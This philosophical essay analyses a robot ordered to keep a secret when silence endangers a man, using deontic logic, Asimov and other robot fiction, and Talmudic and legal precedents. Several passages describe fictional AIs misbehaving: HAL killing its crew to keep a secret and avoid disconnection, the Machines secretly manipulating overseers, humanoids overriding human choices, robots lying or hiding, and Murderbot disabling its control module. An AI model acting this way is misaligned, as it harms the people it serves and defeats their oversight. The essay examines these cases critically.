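A military version of the dilemma is closer to the silence case, because a soldier acts within a chain of command. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017) asked people to judge a decision to launch a strike on terrorists that endangered a child, or to cancel it and risk an attack. According to a summary in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, people held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling than for launching, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either. Malle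 and colleagues suggest that people are slower to see machines as part of a social structure, and so slower to accept the justifications that structure gives them. By the same reasoning, "the governor told me to" would excuse a human servant more than the robot, which would be strange, since only the robot had no choice.

Other researchers have found different patterns. In a trolley experiment reported in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, people rated an AI's conduct as less moral than a human's, whether the agent acted or not. *Should Moral Decisions be Different for Human and Artificial Cognitive Agents?* reports that people blamed a humanoid robot less than they blamed a human. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that people blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was human or machine.

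This applies only imperfectly to the tunnel. In the mine, acting kills someone and nobody has ordered the robot to do anything, whereas in Version A a shout kills nobody and the difficulty comes entirely from the order. Still, Malle and Scheutz note that in earlier studies between a quarter and a third of participants either denied that the robot had moral capacities or held its programmers responsible. People who think that way would presumably blame the governor in the tunnel case.

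## Can an agent be bound by two duties it cannot both fulfil?

In Version B, the robot's silence keeps the governor's silver hidden but lets the man die, so it seems the robot ought to keep silent and also ought to speak.

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, uses O for "it ought to be that". Let S mean that the robot keeps silent and W that it warns the man. Then O(S) and O(W) both seem true. They don't contradict each other, even though the robot can't do both. Contradicting O(S) would require "not O(S)", the claim that the robot has no duty to keep silent.

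To get a contradiction we need two more principles. One is that duties combine, so an agent who ought to do A and ought to do B ought to do both. Philosophers call this agglomeration. The other is that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the derivation, which for the robot goes like this:

1. O(S). The robot ought to keep silent.
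2. O(W). The robot ought to warn the man.
3. The robot cannot do both S and W.
4. If O(A) and O(B), then O(A and B). (Agglomeration)
5. So O(S and W). (From 1, 2 and 4)
6. If O(A), then the agent can do A. ("Ought" implies "can")
7. So it is not the case that O(S and W). (From 3 and 6)

Lines 5 and 7 contradict each other, so at least one of the assumptions is false. Line 3 must be true in the story. The philosophers E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg rejected line 6, while Bernard Williams and Bas van Fraassen rejected line 4. Those who deny that real dilemmas exist reject line 1 or line 2.

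Line 6 is open to doubt. Suppose the robot has a filter that cuts off any mention of the tunnels. If "ought" implies "can", that filter would release the robot from its duty to warn anyone, which seems too easy a way to escape a duty.

But giving up line 4 or line 6 isn't enough, because another derivation uses neither. Warning the man means breaking the silence, so if the robot ought to warn him, it apparently ought not to keep silent. Silence is then both obligatory and forbidden. Most logicians rule this out because they hold that whatever is obligatory is permitted, and whatever is permitted is not forbidden. Even Lemmon thought that a deontic logic without this rule would contain only truisms and paradoxes.

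Defenders of dilemmas therefore usually attack the step from "ought to warn" to "ought not to keep silent". That step depends on a principle called inheritance, under which a duty to do A brings a duty to do B if doing A guarantees B. The principle can give strange results. If the robot ought to warn a man in danger, then it ought to be that a man is in danger, because the robot cannot warn him otherwise. Terrance McConnell, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, still regards inheritance as basic, and thinks opponents of dilemmas do better to rely on this derivation than on the more famous one above.

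### Ross and the duty that gives way

One answer is that the robot never had two duties in the full sense. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, called keeping a promise or relieving distress a *prima facie* duty, meaning something that would be one's duty if no other moral consideration applied. When two such duties conflict, the agent must study the situation and judge which is more pressing, and only that one is the agent's actual duty. Ross compared a *prima facie* duty to the pull of gravity, which tends to move a body in a certain direction, although the body's actual movement depends on all the forces acting on it.

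On this view, lines 1 and 2 can both describe prima facie duties, but they can't both describe actual ones, so the derivation can't begin.

One of Ross's own examples is close to Version B. A man who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose may break the appointment to prevent a serious accident. Ross doesn't think that just any gain justifies breaking a promise. If keeping it would do 1,000 units of good for one person, he denies that one should break it to do 1,001 units for somebody else. The difference in Version B is much larger, because a man's life is worth far more than a hiding place for silver.

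It is also unclear how strong the robot's duty of silence was. Ross thinks a citizen's duty to obey the law comes partly from gratitude, partly from an implicit promise made by living in the country, and partly from the good the laws do. A paid servant has similar ties to her master. The robot never promised anything and may have nothing to be grateful for, so perhaps its only reason to obey is the good the governor's orders do.

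Ross was certain about the general principles but not about particular cases. He compared judging an act to judging a poem, which may be beautiful in some respects and not in others, with no rule for adding them up. That seems to describe how people decide, but it doesn't much help an engineer who has to write the decision down in advance.

The duty that gives way doesn't vanish. Someone who rightly breaks a promise feels, in Ross's words, "not indeed shame or repentance, but certainly compunction", and owes the other person some kind of amends. The robot may not be capable of compunction, but it can make amends. After shouting, it should tell the governor that the secret is out so that he can move the silver. A robot that deleted the order once a more important duty came up would have no reason to do this.

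### Williams and what remains afterwards

Williams thought this still made the conflict look too tidy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) quotes his complaint that it falsifies moral thought to insist that "one of the conflicting oughts must be totally rejected", as though it had never applied. The entry gives the example of an officer in an overcrowded lifeboat who beats drowning people away with an oar. He saves as many lives as anyone could have. Afterwards he is in torment, and it would be obtuse to tell him not to give it a second thought because he did what morality required. Williams called this agent-regret. A newspaper reader might regret that people drowned, but the officer also regrets that he was the one who kept them out of the boat.

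Williams accepted that "ought" implies "can" and gave up agglomeration, the principle that if you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, quotes his reason, which is that someone who understands such a conflict thinks he ought to do each thing, but not that he ought to do both. The same is true of "can", since the robot can keep silent and it can warn the man, but it can't do both.

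Beirlaen agrees with Williams about what a conflict is, but argues that giving up agglomeration altogether blocks too many inferences we need. Suppose the governor tells the robot either to lock the mine gate tonight or to stand guard beside it, and the robot also has an order not to touch the lock. It ought to stand guard, but it has to combine the two orders to work that out, and it can't do so without agglomeration. Beirlaen's own example, taken from the philosopher John Horty, is a pacifist who ought either to fight or to do alternative service, and who ought not to fight.

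His solution is to let duties combine only if the agent can fulfil them together. The robot can obey both orders about the gate, so they combine. It can't both warn the man and keep silent, so those duties don't combine and line 5 no longer follows.

### Marcus and the unlucky world

Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that rules can lead to dilemmas without contradicting each other. By her definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rules are consistent if "there is some possible world in which they are all obeyable". "Keep the vault secret" and "Warn people who are in danger" are consistent, because both could be obeyed in a world where nobody ever wandered near the shaft. "Always lock the gate" and "Never lock the gate" cannot both be obeyed in any world where there is a gate to lock.

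This is little comfort to someone who is already in a dilemma. The encyclopedia gives the example of a defence lawyer who must keep her client's confidences and must also tell the court if he lies under oath. She could obey both rules if clients never lied, but that doesn't help her when one does.

Marcus's point is more useful to the governor than to the robot. If the conflict comes from the circumstances, he can keep both rules and change the circumstances, for instance by replacing the thin boards over the shaft with an iron grating. This would not work if the rules themselves contradicted each other.

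### The case against real dilemmas

Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, defines a genuine dilemma as a situation in which the agent acts morally wrongly whatever she does, and blame or guilt would be appropriate either way. To say that the robot faced such a dilemma is a strong claim, because it means that people could rightly condemn it for shouting and could also rightly have condemned it for keeping quiet.

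Many philosophers think an agent can never be bound by two duties it cannot both fulfil. One of their reasons is that a moral theory should guide people, and a theory that requires two incompatible acts leaves them no way to do what they should. They also point out that there can be an answer to what the robot ought to do even when we can't say what it is. We might be unsure about Version B only because we don't know what the silver is for.

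If the two duties were equal, those who deny that genuine moral dilemmas exist would say that the robot must fulfil one or the other, as with a rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning people. This answer is less convincing when every option is forbidden. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice* (1979), a concentration camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will be killed, and tells her that both will die if she refuses. One could say that she was only required to save one of them, and so did nothing wrong, but that doesn't seem to capture what happened to her.

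Those who deny that there are moral dilemmas reply to Williams that regret differs from guilt. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will regret the pain she causes, but she has done nothing wrong. Guilt includes a belief that one has done wrong. So a defender of dilemmas who says that the officer in the lifeboat should feel guilt, and not just regret, assumes what he wants to prove. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, examined the main reasons for believing in dilemmas and found them insufficient. Fives (2024) argued that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that a better one had defeated.

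Even real feelings of guilt don't show that someone did wrong. In another of McConnell's examples, a boy on a sled slides under the car of a man who is driving carefully and could not have seen him. The driver feels guilty, although he isn't at fault. Most people would understand why he feels that way, and would find it odd if he calmly announced that he owed the parents no apology.

I think the objection about guilt succeeds against the argument from feelings, but it leaves open whether there are dilemmas of some other kind.

 

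Lisa Tessman's work suggests one such kind. She distinguishes requirements whose violation can be made up for by some other good from those whose violation harms someone more than any benefit could make up for. If two requirements of the second kind conflict, she argues, the agent will fail morally whatever it does. Version B doesn't seem to be such a conflict, because the governor can find another place for his silver, while nobody can compensate the man at the bottom of the shaft. As long as only silver is at stake, the robot probably ought to speak, and owes the governor an explanation afterwards. This would be harder to say if the secret also kept people alive.

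### What a contradiction does to a machine

People with contradictory beliefs usually muddle through. A machine that reasons by standard logic may not, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose the robot accepts all seven lines of the derivation. It can then reason as follows:

- The robot ought to do both S and W. (Line 5)
- So either it ought to do both, or it ought to burn down the granary. (An "either/or" statement is true if one of its halves is true.)
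- But it is not the case that it ought to do both. (Line 7)
- So it ought to burn down the granary.

The granary has nothing to do with the tunnels, and the same steps would also prove that the robot ought not to burn it down. The robot wouldn't necessarily start a fire. But if it checks its plans by working out whether its rules require them, it will find that they require every plan and its opposite, so the rules no longer restrain it.

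Giving up "ought" implies "can" removes line 7, but conflicting duties still lead to an absurd conclusion. Suppose the robot has orders to keep silent and not to keep silent, written O(S) and O(not S). Agglomeration gives O(S and not S). Everything follows from "S and not S", so by inheritance the robot ought to do everything.

Beirlaen's restriction blocks that step, because the robot can't both keep silent and not keep silent. But another derivation avoids the restriction. Let G stand for burning down the granary. From O(S), inheritance gives O(S or G). The robot can fulfil both O(S or G) and O(not S) by speaking and burning down the granary, so we can combine them under the restricted rule. The only way to fulfil both is to burn down the granary, so O(G) follows.

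An engineer can close this gap by writing the duties as "keep the secret" and "save the man", and limiting inheritance to what follows from logic alone. These duties conflict only because of the facts about the tunnel, so logic alone no longer leads to the conclusion about the granary. Following Williams, Beirlaen recommends describing conflicts this way and suggests that doing so might avoid known problems with restricting agglomeration.

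### Rules that hold unless a stronger one defeats them

Another approach is to stop the robot from drawing both conclusions. Horty does this in his book *Reasons as Defaults* with default logic, which deals with rules that normally hold but have exceptions. Most people who are told that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety can fly, and they take it back when they learn that Tweety is a penguin. In standard logic, a new fact never cancels a conclusion that followed from the old ones.

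Horty treats a reason as the premise of a default, which is a rule for moving from that premise to a conclusion. The conclusion stands unless a stronger default defeats it. The silence case needs two:

- **Secrecy:** if the governor has ordered silence, keep silent.
- **Rescue:** if someone will die without a warning, warn him.

Before the man arrives, only the secrecy default applies, so the robot keeps silent. Once he reaches the tunnel, both defaults apply, and the robot can't act on both.

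Suppose the governor has given rescue priority over secrecy. An outcome is acceptable if the robot acts on a set of defaults that nothing stronger defeats, and leaves out no default that it could and should have added. Acting on secrecy alone is unacceptable, because the rescue default also applies, conflicts with secrecy and has priority. Acting on rescue alone is acceptable, because the only default left out is the one that rescue defeats. So the only acceptable outcome is that the robot warns the man. The secrecy default remains among its rules and will apply again tomorrow when a neighbour asks about the tunnels.

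Without the priority of rescue over secrecy, the rescue default still conflicts with acting on secrecy but is no longer strong enough to defeat it. The robot also can't add rescue without contradicting itself, so acting on secrecy alone is acceptable. By the same reasoning, so is acting on rescue alone. Either outcome is therefore acceptable, whether the man lives and the secret is revealed or the secret is kept and the man dies.

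Horty offers two ways of turning these outcomes into duties, which a review of his book *Reasons as Defaults* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews relates to credulous and sceptical reasoning. On the credulous approach, the robot ought to do whatever at least one acceptable outcome supports. It therefore ought to keep silent and ought to warn the man, but it has no duty to do both, since no outcome includes both. This is close to Williams's position. On the sceptical approach, the robot ought to do only what every acceptable outcome supports. It then has a duty to do one or the other, but neither in particular, which is what opponents of dilemmas say about equal claims.

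Neither approach determines which duty the robot should fulfil. It could pick at random, but then it would let the man die about half the time to protect a vault of silver. Default logic doesn't determine which duty should take priority, so somebody has to supply that. The priority can vary from case to case, unlike in Asimov's laws, where it is fixed. Horty extends the theory to reasoning about how strong the reasons are, so a further default could put rescue above secrecy when a life is in danger and below it when the man risks only a twisted ankle.

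## What do robot stories show about ranking the rules?

Asimov worded his Three Laws as a strict ranking, but in the first story that states all three, the robot instead weighs them against each other and gets stuck.

### A robot that runs in circles

In Asimov's *Runaround*, two engineers, Powell and Donovan, go to an abandoned mining station on Mercury. The photocell banks that protect the station from the sun are failing, and the men will roast unless they can repair them with selenium. Donovan tells their robot, Speedy, to fetch some from a pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later, Speedy still hasn't come back. It is running in a circle around the pool, and when the men get near enough to call, it answers with snatches of Gilbert and Sullivan.

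Powell works out that two of the laws have reached a balance. Speedy is as expensive as a battleship, so its makers strengthened the Third Law, which requires a robot to protect itself. Volcanic gas at the pool damages iron, the main material in robots, and the danger grows as Speedy gets closer. Donovan gave his order casually, and in this story an order given without urgency has less force, so the Second Law draws Speedy towards the pool only weakly.

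Asimov gives no formula, but a simple model illustrates the idea. Suppose the order pulls the robot toward the pool with a constant strength k, and the danger pushes it away with strength a/r², where r is its distance from the pool. The two are equal when k = a/r², so r = √(a/k). With a = 16 and k = 1, the robot settles at a distance of 4. At 5, the push falls to 0.64, so the robot moves back in. At 3, the push is about 1.8, so it moves back out. The model doesn't explain why the robot keeps running, since it could stand still anywhere at that distance of 4.

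A firmer order, with k = 4, shrinks the radius to 2, which still leaves the robot short of the pool. Even if it could scoop up selenium from half a unit away, k would have to be 64 to bring it that close. The engineers try raising a instead. Hoping to drive Speedy home, they make the area near the pool more dangerous by throwing down oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide in the heat. In the model, raising a to 64 increases the radius to 8. Speedy backs away, but drifts back to where it was as the gas disperses.

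A robot that ranked the laws strictly would have gone straight into the gas, because the Second Law outranks the Third however casually Donovan gives the order. But it would also have gone in for an order as trivial as fetching his hat.

Powell finally walks out into the sunlight, too far to get back alive without Speedy's help. The First Law forbids Speedy to let him die, and Powell is betting that it will override the other two laws. In the model, his danger adds a third force towards him, much stronger than the other two. Speedy hesitates, then carries him into the shade. Afterwards Donovan sends Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium "at all cost", and the robot is back in forty-two minutes.

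The men's lives had depended on the selenium from the start. But as Donovan remembers it, he only told Speedy that they needed some and where to find it. Like the governor, he gave an order without the reason, so Speedy apparently didn't know the First Law was involved.

"Runaround" is mainly about a conflict of obligations, but one of the rules also defeats its own purpose. The makers strengthened the Third Law to preserve an expensive machine. As a result, Speedy spends hours in corrosive gas and is limping by the time the men come back with the acid.

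Under Asimov's strict ranking, a robot could not keep a vital secret if the man at the tunnel risked even a twisted ankle. A robot that weighed its laws could, but it could also get stuck. Roger Clarke says programmers would have to make robots recognise a deadlock and then choose arbitrarily. A deadlock is easy to recognise when a robot is running around a pool, but it would be much harder to recognise at the tunnel, because a robot stuck between speaking and keeping quiet says nothing, which looks just like obedience.

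### "Go lose yourself"

If the force of an order depends on how someone gives it, a bad mood can make a careless remark binding. This happens in "Little Lost Robot", which Asimov reprinted in his 1950 collection *I, Robot*. Gerald Black, a physicist who is behind on his work, tells a robot called Nestor 10 to go lose itself, with a string of insults. Nestor 10 hides among sixty-two robots of the same model on a cargo ship, and all sixty-three deny being the missing one.

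The robot misunderstands Black, who only meant that he wanted to be left alone. A human assistant would have taken his swearing as a sign that he didn't mean the words literally, but for the robot it makes the order stronger. Nobody can countermand the order, because Black gave it with the greatest possible urgency and had the most authority over that robot.

Nestor 10 is also one of the robots that have only the first half of the First Law, without the inaction clause. The government wanted such robots because physicists at the base sometimes worked in gamma radiation that was safe for half an hour, and ordinary robots kept rushing in to drag them out. When the radiation was stronger, it destroyed the robots' brains before they reached the physicists. When the physicists explained that there was no danger, the robots replied that a man might forget the time and stay for an hour. Because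 the inaction clause was over-inclusive, the government removed it altogether.

Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, sees that this would let a robot drop a heavy weight over a man, knowing it was quick enough to catch the weight, and then decide not to. At the tunnel, a robot with the same half of the law could light the man's way in, knowing it could warn him in time, and then say nothing.

Secrecy makes the search much harder. The public tolerates robots only because it believes that every one has the full First Law. To hide the exception, the government had the whole model made without serial numbers. Now nobody can pick out the robot that could expose the secret, and the ship it is hiding on was due to carry it away. This is the collection's closest case to Version A, because a precaution meant to protect the secret has put it at risk.

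Calvin tries to find Nestor 10 by dropping a weight towards a man and deflecting it at the last moment. All sixty-three robots jump up to save him, including Nestor 10, which is pretending to be normal. She then tells the robots that electric cables between them and the man will kill any robot that touches one, and repeats the test. She expects the normal robots to jump anyway, but none move. One robot, almost certainly Nestor 10, has persuaded the others that a robot that dies on the way saves nobody, while one that survives might save someone else later.

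The argument is quite good, and because of it, sixty-two robots with the full First Law sit still while a man seems about to be crushed. Even under the highest-ranked law, a robot has to judge whether acting would do any good, and others can influence that judgement. For example, a governor who convinced the robot that the man with the lantern was deaf wouldn't need to order it to keep silent.

### Harm from telling and harm from hiding

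Ranking doesn't help when both sides of the conflict fall under the same law. In "Liar!", also in *I, Robot*, a manufacturing accident gives a robot named Herbie the ability to read minds. It can see that bad news hurts people, so it interprets the First Law as forbidding bad news. It tells Calvin that the colleague she loves is in love with her. It tells Peter Bogert, a mathematician, that the company's research director has resigned and that Bogert will succeed him. In fact, the colleague is about to marry someone else, and the director hasn't resigned.

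Up to this point Herbie's rule is defeating its own purpose, because each lie avoids a disappointment now and causes a worse one later. Then Calvin, furious, confronts Herbie with a conflict of obligations. Herbie knows what went wrong in its assembly. Bogert and the director badly want the answer, but getting it from a machine would hurt their pride. Calvin repeats that Herbie must tell them, because silence hurts them, and must not tell them, because the answer hurts them too. Herbie screams, collapses, and never speaks again.

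This dilemma seems soluble, though she calls it insoluble. The two harms are unlikely to be exactly equal, and most people would accept some hurt pride to solve an important problem. Herbie fails because it treats every hurt as absolutely forbidden. Clarke reports that in Asimov's later novels, a more advanced robot compares the harms and, if they are exactly equal, chooses one unpredictably and sticks to it.

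HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has a problem more like Version B. According to LIMSWiki's *HAL (robot)*, HAL was built to process information "without distortion or concealment", but its orders were to keep the discovery of an alien monolith secret for reasons of national security. HAL became paranoid and decided to kill the crew. Once they were dead, it could keep the secret without deceiving anyone on board.

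Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed that people caught between two good rules should change the circumstances so that they can keep both. HAL changes the circumstances by killing the people the conflict was about. An engineer who tells a machine to avoid conflicts between its rules would also have to say which ways of avoiding them are acceptable.

However, the secrecy order may not have caused the killings. LitCharts' *2001*, a guide to Arthur C. Clarke's novel, says that the strain of hiding the truth led HAL to make errors, but that HAL might have endured the strain if the crew hadn't threatened to disconnect it. The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in “2001”?* quotes the film's director, Stanley Kubrick, who said in 1969 that HAL had an emotional crisis because it "could not accept evidence of his own fallibility". On Kubrick's account, HAL might have killed the crew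 even without the secrecy order.

A line that appears with Dennett's *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020) compares HAL to a neurotic who can't observe his own symptoms and would deny making mistakes. If that comparison is right, the crew couldn't have discovered the problem by asking HAL.

### Safe and unfree

A robot that always puts safety above obedience will disobey any order that carries some risk. The robots that dragged physicists out of harmless radiation did this on a small scale. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", published in Astounding Science Fiction in July 1947, robots called humanoids treat everyone this way. Their Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm".

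The main character, Underhill, sells ordinary robots. When a humanoid asks him to sign over his property, he says he would rather run his own business and take care of himself. It replies that the Prime Directive makes this impossible. After he runs a red light, another humanoid tells him that driving is too dangerous for humans and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. According to *Perfect Servants* (Stoddard, 2006), the humanoids also don't let Underhill's wife cook, because kitchens contain knives and hot surfaces, or read novels, because novels are about unhappy people. If someone finds this frustrating, the humanoids operate on that person's brain to remove the wish to rebel.

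The humanoids keep people from injury, but they sacrifice the other half of their directive, to serve and obey, and they defeat the purpose of guarding people if that purpose is to let them live well. Both problems come from combining a very broad idea of harm with a rule that preventing any harm takes priority over any order. At the tunnel, a humanoid would warn the man with the lantern, then take the lantern away, carry him home and never let him go out alone again.

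Stoddard points out that Williamson's directive and Asimov's laws make nearly the same demands, yet Asimov saw a chance to improve human life and Williamson saw a threat to freedom. He thinks both were also writing about the growing power of governments. Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot*, shows how close the two visions are. Huge computers called the Machines plan the world's economy, but small errors have begun to appear, such as a canal running two months late and a steel company producing too much. Calvin suspects the Machines are causing the errors deliberately, to weaken powerful people who want to get rid of them. She thinks they apply the First Law to humanity as a whole and have concluded that humanity would suffer without them.

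Calvin says that if an executive tends to ignore part of a Machine's advice, the Machine slants its next answer so that he does what it wanted anyway. When the World Co-ordinator asks for an explanation, the Machine replies only that "the matter admits of no explanation". Calvin takes this to mean that the truth would hurt people's pride, and that the Machine has decided, without any order, that they are better off not knowing. The Co-ordinator finds this horrible. Calvin thinks it may be wonderful, though she admits that she is guessing.

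### Changing the laws

In 1985 Asimov turned the Machines' reasoning into a new law and put it above the others. According to Clarke, this Zeroth Law forbids a robot to injure humanity, or to let humanity come to harm by doing nothing. The First Law then applies only where it doesn't conflict with the Zeroth. Asimov wanted to fix a defect in the original laws, which would require a robot to protect one person even if this put the survival of the human race at risk.

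In the novel, a roboticist objects that one can see an injury to a person but can't point to humanity or see an injury to it. A robot adds that the First Law deals with individuals and certainties, while the new law deals with "vague groups and probabilities".

The Zeroth Law also doesn't resolve Version C of the silence case. The two hundred people in hiding are not humanity, so the robot still faces the same conflict under the First Law. Clarke quotes a later story in which robots don't try to judge people's talent or usefulness and simply "go by numbers". That rule would handle the conflict better, but the robot would still have to know, or at least suspect, that people were hiding in the gallery.

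In Version B, the Zeroth Law could make things worse. The governor might say that the future of humanity depends on his silver, and if the robot believed him, it would have to let the man die. The robot might also reach that conclusion on its own. Clarke expects robots under the revised laws to be more paternalistic, because they would trust their own judgement of what is good for people.

Roger MacBride Allen went in almost the opposite direction. He wrote three authorised novels set in Asimov's world, beginning with *Caliban*, which Open Library's *Isaac Asimov's Caliban* dates to 1993. The title character is a robot with no laws at all, but other robots in the series follow four New Laws. In the wording given by TV Tropes' *Isaac Asimov's Caliban*, they come to this:

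1. A robot may not injure a human being.
2. It must cooperate with human beings, unless this conflicts with the First Law.
3. It must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the First Law.
4. Otherwise it may do anything it likes.

Self-protection no longer ranks below the Second Law, so nobody could order one of these robots into corrosive gas just to fetch a hat. Replacing obedience with cooperation also helps in Version A. The governor wants people to stay alive, so a robot cooperating with him would warn the man even though the governor had told it to say nothing. In Version B, the governor wants silence and the man would want a warning, but the law requires cooperation with "human beings" without specifying which ones.

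The First New Law has no inaction clause, so it doesn't require a warning in any version. If the Second Law doesn't settle the matter, the Fourth leaves the robot free to speak or keep quiet. A kind robot would save the man, but a lazy one could let him fall without breaking a law. Calvin's objection about the falling weight also applies here.

In *Utopia*, the third of these novels, Governor Alvar Kresh faces a different problem from the earlier governor's. The surface of his planet may become uninhabitable within a few years, and a scientist proposes to break up a comet and use it to dig a channel from the southern ocean to the northern ice cap. Many people fear that this would destroy the planet, and robots that follow the Three Laws might not allow it. But the inaction clause also forbids them to stand by while the climate fails. The review *Isaac Asimov's Utopia by Roger MacBride Allen*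 doesn't mention any order of secrecy, and the case is closer to Version C, with everyone on the planet at risk whichever way Kresh decides.

Martha Wells's *Murderbot Diaries* are about a part-human security robot that has disabled its "governor module", the device that controls it. Slocombe and Dennis (2021) note in *Enforcing Machine Ethics* that disabling the module lets Murderbot ignore corrupt people's orders and save lives. Murderbot could also become a mass murderer, but it prefers to watch television serials. Disabling the module turns out well because Murderbot is decent, which its makers had no way of knowing in advance.

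Slocombe and Dennis also note that such a device could stop a machine from thinking of a forbidden act, from wanting to do it, or only from carrying it out. If the robot at the tunnel couldn't think of a warning, it would have nothing to tell the governor when he came home. A robot that thought of the warning but couldn't give it would at least know that the order had led to someone's death, and could ask the governor to change it.

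### What a story can prove

Clarke treats Asimov's stories as thought experiments about a design. Used this way, a single story can refute a general claim. "Liar!" is a counterexample to the claim that a robot with the Three Laws could never harm anyone, provided that hurt feelings count as harm and that Herbie, the story's mind-reading robot, really does follow the laws. The counterexample holds even though nobody has built a robot that reads minds.

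A story is weak evidence about how a real machine would behave. Speedy circles the pool because Asimov gave it a brain in which laws act like forces. An engineer could build a robot that obeyed the same laws without circling, and only tests can show what real systems do. Slocombe and Dennis use the Murderbot books to bring out conceptual problems, and say they aren't judging whether Wells describes the technology accurately.

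The stories also can't show how often such failures would happen. Asimov said that the Three Laws had "just enough ambiguity" to supply the conflicts he needed for new plots. He was looking for cases in which the laws go wrong, so he had little reason to write about robots that did their jobs without trouble.

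## How do human law and custom treat obedience that defeats the purpose?

Religious teachers and lawyers dealt with people who obeyed rules too literally long before anyone wrote stories about robots. The closest human counterpart of the silent robot is probably a man in the Talmud, a collection of Jewish law and debate. Greene (2023), in *Four people who are not fooling God TB Sotah 21 and 22*, quotes the passage in which Rabbi Yehoshua counts the "foolish man of piety" among the people who "erode the world". The text's example is a man who sees a woman drowning in a river, decides that it would be improper to look at her while she is undressed, and doesn't save her.

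### The foolish pietist

*The Pious Fool* (Friedman and Friedman, 2018) takes two more examples from the Jerusalem Talmud. In one, a man sees a child drowning but first takes off his phylacteries, the small leather boxes of scripture that observant Jews wear for prayer. OU Torah's *Foolish Piety* explains that water would ruin them, and that by the time he has them off, the child has drowned. In the other, a man can save a girl from rape only by killing her attacker. Jewish law requires him to do so, but he refuses because he doesn't want to commit murder.

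The man with the phylacteries does mean to help, and his only mistake is what he does first. A robot that tried to reach the governor for permission before shouting would make the same mistake.

Leviticus forbids people to stand idly by while a neighbour's life is in danger, so Rav Pinhas Epstein asked why the rabbis called the man at the river a fool and not an evildoer. *Sota 21a-b* (2015), a short commentary on the passage, suggests that other people may be near enough to save the woman, and that the man is a fool because he doesn't hurry to do it himself. That answer would not apply to the robot, because it is alone at the tunnel.

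In Jewish law, saving a life overrides nearly every other commandment. Sefaria's *Pikuach Nefesh* collects translations of the rabbis' reasons for this. Rabbi Nathan argued for breaking one Sabbath "in order to keep many Sabbaths". This is Version A's reasoning, since breaking the rule once serves the rule's own purpose. But it seems to give no reason to save someone who will die before the next Sabbath.

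Shmuel, a later rabbi, cited a verse in Leviticus that says a person shall "live by" the commandments, and concluded that nobody should die by them. Another rabbi, Rava, thought this was the only argument that nobody could refute. The argument depends on what the commandments as a whole are for, so it also covers rules, such as modesty, whose own purpose has nothing to do with survival. Taken alone, the pietist's choice looks like Version B, because he protects his modesty and a woman dies for it. Shmuel's argument turns it into Version A by appealing to the purpose of the whole law. The same argument could apply to the governor's silver, but only if the governor's orders as a whole exist for the good of the town.

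The rabbis also considered what to do in doubt. If a sick man says he must eat on a fast day and a doctor says he needn't, he should eat. One rabbi held that he should eat even if a hundred doctors disagree with him. If the doctor says he must eat and the patient refuses, people should still feed him, because the illness may have confused him. In both cases, people should follow whoever thinks a life is at risk. Aquinas, when he discussed the city gates, told people in doubt to follow the letter of the law. A robot that couldn't tell whether it was in Version A or Version B would keep silent under his rule and shout under the rabbis'. Neither rule is much help if the robot suspects it is in Version C, where there are lives at risk on both sides.

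The principle has exceptions. A person should die rather than commit idolatry, murder or certain sexual sins, and in a time of persecution should die rather than break even a minor commandment. The man who wouldn't strike the rapist was in effect applying the exception for murder to a killing that the law required.

Sefaria also includes an account from the Jewish revolt against the Seleucid king in the second century BCE. Soldiers attacked a group of rebels on the Sabbath, and because the rebels would not fight on that day, about a thousand men, women and children died. Unlike the man at the river, the rebels gave up their own lives for the rule rather than somebody else's. When Mattathias, a leader of the revolt, heard of the deaths, he and his companions reasoned that if everyone did the same, their enemies would soon wipe them out. They decreed that from then on they would defend themselves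 on the Sabbath.

### Reading a law by its purpose

Courts have several ways to avoid punishing a person who broke the letter of a law for a good reason. The simplest is to decide that the law never applied to the case. Blackstone (1765), in *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, describes a law in Bologna that severely punished anyone who "drew blood in the streets". When a man had a fit in the street, a surgeon opened one of his veins, then a standard treatment. After a long debate, the court decided that the law did not apply to the surgeon. Blackstone concluded that judges should depart a little from a literal reading when it leads to an absurd result.

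The case may have been harder than Blackstone suggests. According to Law and Religion Forum's *Blood in Bologna* (2013), Samuel von Pufendorf, Blackstone's source for the story, said the statute also required people to take its words exactly, "without any interpretation". That requirement, much like a governor telling a robot to make no exceptions, put the surgeon in real danger. There may never have been a trial, since the story could have begun as a law teacher's example.

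The post also suggests that people in medieval Bologna might not have found the charge absurd. Many of them thought that shedding blood was polluting even when it healed someone, and church law in many places let priests practise medicine but not surgery. The surgeon did nothing the lawmakers were worried about if they wanted to stop street fights, but he did exactly what they meant to prevent if they wanted to keep blood off the streets. In that second case, the court had to weigh the patient's health against the cleanliness of the street. Whether the case belongs to Version A or Version B therefore depends on a purpose that nobody wrote down.

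Reading a law by its purpose can also deny a person something that its wording would give them. Blackstone describes a law under which sailors who abandoned a ship in a storm lost it to those who stayed aboard. In one storm, everyone left except a passenger who was too ill to move. The ship came safely into port, and he claimed it. Blackstone says the learned all agreed that he should not have it, because the law was meant to reward people who risked their lives to save a ship, which he had not done.

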